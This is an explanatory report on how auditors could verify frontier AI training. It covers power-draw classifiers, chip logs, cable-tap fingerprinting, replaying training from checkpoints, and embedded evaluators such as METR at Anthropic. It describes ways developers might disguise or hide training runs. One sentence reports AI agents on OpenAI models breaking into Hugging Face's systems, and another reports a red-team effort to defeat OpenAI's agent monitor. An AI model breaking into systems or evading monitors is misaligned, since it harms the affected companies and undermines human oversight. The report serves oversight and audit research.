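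*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that real chips already report. Its data cover 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 workloads that run a finished model, and 19 unrelated to machine learning. Collecting more detailed readings can greatly increase a chip's work. An earlier system, WAVE, used internal counters that added 1,200 to 5,300 percent.

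An operator can falsify what a chip reports about itself, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). The study instead used an external probe to measure the power going into a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. It recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, running a finished model, and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The study also tested four ways of disguising training. A version of the classifier designed to resist evasion detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of them, even though it had not been trained on examples of the disguise being tested.

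In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a chip, fitted a model to the permitted work alone, and flagged anything that did not resemble it. This caught at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the permitted work is being recorded, the monitor will treat training as normal and give no sign that anything is wrong. An auditor would therefore have to choose the work for that recording and watch the operator carry it out.

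None of these tests gives a false-alarm rate for a working data centre, where thousands of chips do different jobs on the same supply. The method of Kimpson and colleagues is also much less useful during hours the developer has declared as training, because training a second model then would not stand out as forbidden work. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to detect, because a model generating attempts at a task could look a lot like one serving users.

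### Logs made by the chip

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out which model a chip was training. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work, copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to the developer's storage, and record a hash of the copy. An inspector would later take a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For every hash, the developer would have to produce records of a training run that leads to those weights, and the inspector could test the records by replaying part of the run.

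Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips to have a good chance of finding a very large run. About 4,000 H100s at full speed, or 4 percent of a fleet of 100,000, could complete a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.8 percent chance of holding evidence of the run, and an inspector who examines 60 chips over the year has a 90 percent chance of finding some. For a smaller run of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit's figure is 771 chips.

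These figures are slightly optimistic. A copy saved early in a forbidden run looks the same as one from a permitted run that stopped at that point. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the threshold.

The scheme has no prototype, and Shavit describes several unsolved problems. When one chip pauses to make a copy, all the others working on the same run may have to wait, so frequent copying could slow the run substantially. Many chips also do scientific work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for the chip's software to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the inspector could then draw conclusions only about the rest.

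*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip. This processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the total FLOP behind a finished model. If the receipts did not count the same work twice, this total would show whether the reported figure was right and whether it included every stage.

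Ansari cites estimates that such hardware will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips have it. H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest operator, because chipmakers designed them for debugging and they can be changed through the chip's software.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

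A developer that secretly trains a model will usually want to use it, which means getting the model or its output out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable to the outside world to hash all the data passing in either direction. The developer keeps the data, and the auditor receives only the hashes. The auditor later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same output.

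The developer will worry that the auditor's device leaks trade secrets, and the auditor will worry that the developer has tampered with it. The design therefore uses glass splitters to divide the light in the optical cables, so each side gets a copy of what the device sends and can check it on its own computers. Both sides have to trust the splitters, which they can inspect, but not each other's chips.

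Nobody has built the device yet. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that stock exchanges and military networks already use similar hardware at such speeds. They estimate that a site with 100,000 chips, all serving users at full capacity, would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre, and more sensible storage could greatly reduce this.

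The largest remaining gap is that a re-run doesn't always reproduce a model's output exactly. If the auditor tolerates small differences, a developer could use them to carry hidden data. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues expect that more exact re-runs would close most of this gap. The taps also don't stop a hidden run whose useful result is very short, such as the answer to a single question.

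Training is harder to monitor this way than serving users, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. When chips serve users, a tap around a few hundred of them is enough. In training, many more chips exchange large amounts of data, so the tap may have to go around the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the connections inside the cluster, but they carry so much traffic that the auditor could probably record only samples. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

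An auditor also needs to decide in advance what to do about a hash that doesn't match. The cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which errors are common, and agreeing on steps for investigating a mismatch. Otherwise a cheat could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, or an auditor could accuse an honest developer.

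Cankaya doubts that compute totals are enough to catch covert training and prefers evidence that identifies each workload. An auditor checking a claim about a total, such as "less than 10^26 FLOP", may not need that much detail. Workload evidence would be most useful for the hours that the accounting leaves unexplained, because an auditor can tell from a total that a training run would fit in those hours, but not whether one took place.

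### Data centres that the auditor doesn't know about

All these methods start from a list of known sites or chips. If a developer has a data centre that is not on the list, the meters, logs and taps elsewhere won't detect it. Cankaya and colleagues say their design doesn't address this problem.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because buildings can be hard to find and only a few companies make advanced chips. An auditor could ask the chipmaker for a list of every chip it sold to the developer and its affiliates, then look for each serial number. Chips sold directly are easier to trace than the many that pass through distributors and a large network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge the documents along the way.

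Seeing a chip in its rack isn't conclusive either. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers replaced the missing machines during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the owner to send in particular chips within 24 to 48 hours, or measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. The signal travels at a limited speed, so a quick reply normally means the chip is nearby.

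Some evidence of unreported compute doesn't depend on the chip trade. Ansari mentions infrared images, which can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, and records of electricity use. Such images and records can reveal that a large site exists, but not whose models it trains. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, since people have to build and run any hidden site. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors who relied heavily on checking facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, and they favour combining several kinds of information.

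Unlike a treaty inspector, an auditor working inside a company has access to its accounts. Payments to chipmakers, cloud companies, landlords and electricity suppliers should correspond to sites on the list. The auditor should start from the payments and trace them to the list, because somebody has to pay even for a hidden site. The search should include subsidiaries and close business partners, which could pay on the developer's behalf.

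Older chips limit how small a run an auditor can hope to find. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, that many of these lacked the security features the scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to locate them. At 60 percent utilisation, 5,000 chips like those in the example could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 39 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take more than 21,000 chips. An auditor may be able to trace purchases well enough to rule out a hidden site with 21,000 chips, but probably not one with 5,000. In that case, the auditor can confirm only that the chips on the developer's list were not used for a run that reached the EU's threshold.

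## Testing a training run against its logs and checkpoints

Compute accounting can show that a declared training run fits the chips and hours a developer reported, but not that the chips did the work described in the training log. To test the log, an auditor can replay part of the run from a saved checkpoint, repeating the recorded updates on a trusted machine and checking whether the weights come out the same.

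### How a replay works

1. Before training, the developer lodges hash commitments to the code, the settings, the starting weights and the data, including the order in which the run will use the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, lodges a fingerprint of each one straight away, and records every update in between.
3. The auditor picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of updates between two checkpoints.
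4. The developer hands over the data for each chosen segment and the checkpoint from its start. The auditor confirms that these files match their fingerprints.
5. The auditor repeats the updates and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer recorded at the end of the segment.

As with sampled files, the developer must not know in advance which checkpoints will be chosen. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a design in which the choice depends on a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a blockchain. The choice is made after each pass through the data, and the developer can then delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage.

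Replaying a training run from a checkpoint requires more than the model's weights. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also save the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, the position in the learning-rate schedule (which controls the size of each update), the state of the random-number generator, and the position in the data. Without these, the replay could fail to match the original run even if the developer had reported it honestly.

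A replay tests only the segments it covers. If a developer skips update 51 and then trains honestly from the result, every later update will replay correctly. Replay will reveal the skip only if the auditor samples the segment that contains update 51, so the sampling rule from the audit plan applies here too.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers store most decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

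An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can change the result slightly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes of such differences. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Two types of chip can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Each update starts from the result of the last, so small differences can build up over a long segment.

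### Setting a tolerance

The first replay schemes accepted small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) introduced the method, in which the trainer keeps a log of checkpoints, data and settings that a verifier can use to repeat parts of the run. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that the original purpose was to settle who owned a model, or to check training that a customer had outsourced. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapted the idea for regulators who want to know which data produced a model, and called it proof-of-training-data. Researchers found that such proofs could be forged, and defenders responded by making the trainer fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance.

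Choi and colleagues measure the result of a replay as:

replay error = distance between the replayed and recorded end weights ÷ average distance the two versions moved from the start

Suppose the recorded weights moved 2.00 units during a segment, the replayed weights moved 2.02, and they ended 0.03 apart. The error is the gap divided by the average movement, 0.03 ÷ 2.01, or about 1.5 percent. If the developer had trained on different data from what it logged, the two might end 1.5 units apart, an error of about 75 percent. Dividing by the movement is necessary because a gap of 0.03 would be alarming if the weights had moved only 0.04.

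The auditor can choose the limit by running the declared procedure on several types of chip and measuring how far the results differ. Su, Yao and colleagues did this in *OVIG* (2026) on ten chips with language and image models. They compared gradients, which are the adjustments the software calculates before scaling them and applying them to the weights, because scaling can hide a deviation. They also looked at the whole spread of differences, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

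With fixed settings, the limit wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest results. The same limit wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent with other datasets, settings and chips. It caught every cheat tested, including dropped data, outdated updates and lower-precision arithmetic. The checks added 14.3 percent to the computation. The method does not cover deviations that leave no visible trace in the gradients, or direct tampering with the saved running averages.

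The auditor should also carry out the test runs used to set the limit, because a developer that controlled them could make them vary more than necessary and get a looser limit.

Even if only 0.5 percent of honest segments fail replay, an auditor who replays 299 of them has a 78 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor and developer should therefore agree beforehand on how to investigate a failure, starting with a second replay on another machine.

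Choi and colleagues reduce the number of replays by first running a less compute-intensive test on every segment, based on the temporary effects that each batch has on the weights. Their methods can use as little as 1.3 percent of the original training compute. They accept that a check using much less compute than the run itself will almost certainly miss changes to a few documents.

A tolerance also leaves some room for cheating. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces all the differences between two sets of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance. Some recent systems avoid this by requiring the replay to match exactly.

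### Replaying a 7-billion-parameter fine-tuning run

Xia and colleagues tested exact replay on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The run had 100 updates, with a checkpoint every five. Before the run began, they chose three faults to plant: a false loss figure at update 19, a false report of how far the weights moved at update 35, and a skipped update at update 51.

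The auditor's program then drew a sample of ten updates to check. The first seven passed. At update 35, the log recorded a movement of zero, but the replay produced about 0.085, so the program rejected the run and stopped before checking update 51, which was also in the sample. Update 19 was not in the sample. Separate checks targeting updates 19 and 51 found a fault in each.

Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145, although it replayed only 34 updates, some of them more than once. That is a long time for a spot check, partly because loading the model takes up a larger share of the time in such a short run. Making training exactly repeatable and recording it slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, and the slowdown was largest for the longest passages. In other tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed updates matched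 exactly.

Xia and colleagues also tried checking suspicious updates more often. They ranked updates by sudden changes in loss and by how far the weights moved, then drew most of the sample from the top 15 percent. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, that group contained 9 of 15 updates with a wrongly increased learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, this sampling cut audit time by 49 or 67 percent when the fault was a wrong learning rate, but increased it by 38 percent when the fault was a skipped update. The developer records the figures used for the ranking, so a dishonest developer could smooth them. Purely random sampling seems safer when the auditor suspects deliberate cheating.

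### A run that anyone can check

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model whose updates can be repeated exactly on different types of hardware, including Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the source files, so it stays the same regardless of the number of chips.

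The company trained the model, OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 updates, using 48 H100s for about 28 days. It released the data, the code, a fingerprint for every update, a checkpoint for every 100 updates, and a tool for replaying the updates. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts, and each restart repeated some updates, which let the engineers compare the new fingerprints with the old ones. The paper reports no test with planted faults.

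Training took about five times as long as it would have with standard software on the same 48 chips. Calculating the fingerprints took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second update. The finished model does worse on most tests than OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text.

A single H100 doing the work of all 48 chips in turn would take roughly 22 minutes to replay a typical update. An auditor would have to replay about 50 updates to get from the nearest earlier checkpoint to a randomly chosen update, which would take around 19 hours. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose sharing the work among many independent auditors, each certifying some of the updates.

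### Checking fine-tuning without seeing the weights

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a customer to check a fine-tuning run they have paid a company to do when they aren't allowed to see the model's weights. The scheme replays training in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. A large model would not fit there, so the scheme divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few updates. The customer chooses at random which blocks to check and receives only the result of each check.

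Training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters took 11 to 36 percent longer under this scheme. The scheme also stored 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need at least 64 terabytes. Checking each block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes, and the check allowed for rounding.

Jin and colleagues calculated how likely the 8-billion-parameter version would be to catch cheating. If a company skipped half the updates, checking 5 percent of the blocks would catch it 99 percent of the time. If it replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking 20 percent of the blocks would catch it only 36 percent of the time. Checking 10 percent of the blocks where data enters the model would raise this to 98 percent. If it altered a fifth of the weights at a single update, checking 30 percent of the blocks would catch it about half the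 time. An auditor should therefore choose which blocks to check based on the claim being tested.

The tolerance seems less of a problem in this scheme. In tests, planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase) required changes to the weights that were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. The customer still has to trust that the processor is secure.

### What replay would take at frontier scale

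None of the three systems has come near the scale of a frontier run. Training OPEN-1B took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula for dense models, a ten-thousandth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which is an older model.

| Run | Parameters | Amount of training | Match required | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 updates, at most 1.6 million tokens | Exact | 13–50% longer |
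| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | 80,957 updates, 400 billion tokens | Exact, on several types of hardware | About 5 times as long |
| Jin and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion | Costs measured per 2,048 examples | Within a tolerance | 11–36% longer |
| Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison | 405 billion | About 1.15 million updates, 15.6 trillion tokens | – | – |

The resources needed to replay a run like Llama's depend heavily on segment length. At 14 bytes per weight, each checkpoint would take up about 5.7 terabytes. The table below covers a case where a developer has bunched its false updates into 1 percent of the segments and the auditor wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those segments.

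| Updates per segment | Storage for all checkpoints | Segments to replay | Chip-hours for the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 petabytes | About 260 | 7 million |
| 100 | 65 petabytes | About 295 | 800,000 |
| 10 | 650 petabytes | About 298 | 80,000 |

Replaying short segments takes little compute, but they require a huge amount of storage. Drawing the sample as training proceeds, as in *SciCheck*, would reduce the storage needed. If the auditor drew a sample each day from that day's segments of ten updates, the developer would have to hold about 8.4 petabytes at a time, plus about 1.7 petabytes by the end for the chosen checkpoints. But an auditor who became suspicious later could not go back to deleted checkpoints.

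At 80,000 chip-hours, the replay would use about 0.3 percent as much chip time as the run. Making the run repeatable could take far more. If that made training take five times as long, as it did for OPEN-1B, it would add over 120 million chip-hours. Making a run repeatable only on the same type of chip with the same software adds much less. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. A slowdown of that size would add 0.5 to 2.5 million chip-hours to the Llama run. However, larger runs often split individual layers among chips, and the existing ways to make that step repeatable greatly slow communication between the chips. The auditor would also need a trusted cluster of matching chips, with at least 71 H100s just to hold one checkpoint in memory.

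Chip faults also complicate exact replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one unnoticed calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or roughly 300 to 3,000 errors in a run of Llama's length. If each error changed the result, an auditor who replayed 298 segments of ten updates would find between one and eight mismatches caused by faults rather than cheating. The auditor could ask for the error history of the chips involved, but a careful cheater might disguise false updates as faults, and nobody yet has a reliable statistical test to tell them apart.

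A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show an auditor that it did the recorded calculation without revealing the weights or the data. Existing systems are far too slow for a whole frontier run. One takes about 250 seconds to prove a single LoRA update on a 13-billion-parameter model. For now, an auditor should therefore plan on replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly to make the run repeatable, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. A proof of one full update would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips. They also list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced such a proof for backpropagation, the step that works out how to adjust the weights, on a full language model in the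 arithmetic that chips use. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the method. The design also doesn't yet cover sparse models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

### Testing three claims about practice

Developers often make claims about what they did to the data or the model. Suppose the developer of Model M says it filtered out user chats, excluded a particular dataset, and trained the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons.

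| Claim | What the auditor can check by re-running and matching records | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removed user chats | The filter code turns the raw files into the recorded output, and training used that output | Whether the filter recognises chats well enough |
| A dataset was excluded | The sampled updates used only files in the data manifest, and no file there has the same fingerprint as one in the dataset | Whether an altered or rewritten copy counts as the dataset |
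| Safety training took place | The recorded examples and settings produced the recorded change in the weights, and the released model descends from the result | Whether the examples teach the model to refuse, and whether later training undid the effect |

The auditor can check the filter by re-running its code on a random sample of raw files, which takes much less compute than replaying training. The developer must have deposited fingerprints of the raw files before filtering them, because otherwise it could give the auditor a set that was already clean. But if the raw data contained a million chats and the filter recognised 98 percent of them, 20,000 would reach the model and the replay would still match perfectly. A person therefore has to read a sample of the files that passed and check the code for exceptions, such as a folder that the filter skips.

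It is harder to show that data was not used in training. Changing one comma in a file gives it a new fingerprint, so the auditor must also search the text itself, and someone must decide whether a summary or translation is close enough to count as the same data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* argues that reproducing a log shows only that its account of the training is plausible. If a replay only has to match within a tolerance, a log that leaves out a small dataset might still pass.

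An exact replay of every update, starting from random weights that the developer could not choose, would be strong evidence that the run used only the listed files. If the auditor replays only a sample of segments, they can conclude only that probably few segments used other data. If the run started from an older model's weights, the auditor also needs the records of that model's training, because the developer could have used the excluded dataset then.

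The safety step is usually the easiest to replay because it is much shorter than pretraining. However, a developer could run it with a learning rate so low that the model barely changed, and the replay would still match. The auditor should test the model's behaviour just before and just after the step. The auditor also has to follow the fingerprints from the end of the step to the release, because the developer may have trained the model further in between.

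If the safety step uses reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are partly random, so the developer has to save the random seeds and the grader as well as the attempts. With only the attempts and scores, an auditor could repeat the updates but could not check that the model and grader had produced them. A person also has to read the grader's instructions, because a grader that rewards politeness would not necessarily teach the model to refuse. The tests described above covered only pretraining and fine-tuning, so replay of reinforcement learning is still largely untested.

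For small jobs, a neutral platform could make replay unnecessary by doing the training itself. *AIBoMGen* describes a platform that runs each job in a fixed workflow. Users cannot run their own code, and so far the platform supports only simple classification and prediction tasks. Frontier developers would probably not accept these restrictions for their main runs.

### What a perfect replay leaves unproved

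Even if the auditor replayed every update of Model M and all of them matched, the developer could still have trained a second model on user chats and kept that run out of the log. Only evidence that covers all the developer's chips can address this. The developer could also serve customers a different model from the one the auditor checked. Jin and colleagues extend their scheme to this problem by replaying a sample of the model's answers, though the replaying would have to continue for as long as the model was in use.

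A replay also cannot rule out the earlier case of a helper model trained on user chats. It can confirm that Model M trained on a file of conversations at the recorded point, but not where the conversations came from. If the developer kept the helper's weights and random seeds, the auditor could regenerate a sample of the conversations and check whether they match. A match would show that the helper wrote them, but the helper's own training would need the same audit.

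The helper model may itself have learned from text written by an older model whose checkpoints no longer exist, or by another company's model. A supplier that sold text to the developer may also have kept no record of how the text was made. In these cases, the auditor has to rely on contracts, the chat store's access logs, and interviews with the people who prepared the files.

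## Placing independent observers inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluator can watch decisions that an auditor arriving later would have to reconstruct. Interviews also tend to go better when the auditor already knows the staff and their work.

A log contains only what its designer thought to record. The scheduler may show that an engineer stopped a run after 10 trillion tokens and labelled it "failed", but not that the team had agreed in a meeting a week earlier to start the next run from the same weights. An observer at that meeting would know to count the stopped run, which in the earlier example of a model near the threshold would raise the compute for the model's own training from 9.2 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If a job has no data manifest, an observer can also ask the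 engineer about it that day, whereas a year later the engineer may have forgotten the reason or left the company.

Being on site also helps investigators find out what they haven't received. In summer 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days. They spent six days there instead, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*.

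Observers can still attend only the meetings they know about, and staff can move an awkward decision to a private call. What observers hear is most useful as a lead to check against the scheduler logs, data manifests and approvals.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay with a three-step plan for slowing the improvement of AI models. In the first step, each leading developer would give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei considered this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not other companies followed.

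Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

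UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the same three categories as grounds for redaction, so it is not entirely clear whether the categories limit what METR can see, what it can publish, or both.

METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
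| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, but at the time they were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

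Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Its examples of commercially sensitive information include compute and training details, which are the main subject of a process-based audit. The public will often have to rely on the evaluators' conclusions about these details without seeing the figures.

### Who controls what the observers publish

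Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that reports could leak trade secrets, or that embedded staff could take them to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

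Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

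METR seems to have ended up with much better terms than the companies first wanted. But two reports it published on 5 November describe a broader right to redact than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from both METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and the accompanying assessment of research acceleration. A separate or older agreement may have covered this work.

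METR's acceleration assessment at least includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR notes that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

OpenAI has also promised to bring evaluators inside, according to UA.News. OpenAI said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and leave the findings to the assessors. METR reported in its *Updates* on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The exercise was substantial but temporary, and it covered one system, so it falls short of METR's standing presence at Anthropic.

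### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long kept resident examiners at the largest ones. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency can also subpoena documents, and obstructing an examination is a crime.

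The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 70 OCC staff and 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. That year the bank lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office, where regulators had not stationed anyone. A Senate subcommittee later found that JPMorgan had kept the OCC poorly informed about the trades, and that the OCC had failed to follow up repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

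Silicon Valley Bank failed differently in 2023. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they found. These two cases probably make examiners look worse than they are, because examination reports are confidential and the public rarely learns of the failures examiners prevent.

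| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government agency that supervises the bank | Anthropic chose METR |
| Power to compel documents | Yes, under federal law | None; METR relies on the agreement |
| Legally privileged material | The bank can share it with the agency and keep the privilege against others | Off limits |
| What can follow a finding | The agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove its managers | METR can publish, and Anthropic decides what to change |
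| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | METR publishes its assessments, with redactions |

Bank examiners don't need to publish their findings because their agency can act on confidential ones. METR has no agency to act on its findings, so its influence on Anthropic depends on persuading the company or informing people outside it. A redaction that would hardly matter in a bank examination could therefore leave METR with little influence.

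Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence should also be published because safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute. Cotra's argument applies less to compute totals, because the method for calculating them is fairly settled.

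### Interviews and reports from staff

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. But according to Reuters, companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work to protect trade secrets. An engineer is unlikely to mention a hidden run in front of a manager. One compromise would be to let a company representative attend technical demonstrations but not interviews, and to make the evaluators legally liable for any secrets they leak.

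The choice of people to interview matters as much as privacy. Suppose 20 of a developer's 3,000 employees know about an unreported run. If an observer interviews 60 employees at random, the chance of including any of the 20 is only about one in three. If each of the 20 would speak up only half the time, the chance of hearing about the run falls to 18 percent. Suppose also that 40 employees assign chips or prepare data, and that five of them know. Interviewing ten of these 40 gives a 78 percent chance of reaching at least one who knows. The observer, rather than the developer, should choose whom to interview, and should interview enough people that nobody can easily tell who revealed something.

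Staff also need to be able to approach the observer on their own initiative. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News, but encouragement alone doesn't protect them from retaliation. Federal law protects bank employees who give information to a banking agency, while the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover staff who talk to METR. The developer could protect them by promising in employment contracts not to punish anyone for speaking to the evaluators, and by allowing former employees to speak despite their confidentiality agreements.

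Such a channel will also bring in mistakes and grievances. An observer who hears that "the team trained on chats" should ask for the date, project and file, then check them against the records. The report to the company should leave out details that would identify the source, and the observer may need to check several other projects at the same time so that the choice of project doesn't reveal who spoke.

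### What six people can cover

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He welcomed the access but expected the team, which must also design its own tests, to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, by contrast, get teams of rotating examiners who can draw on decades of experience.

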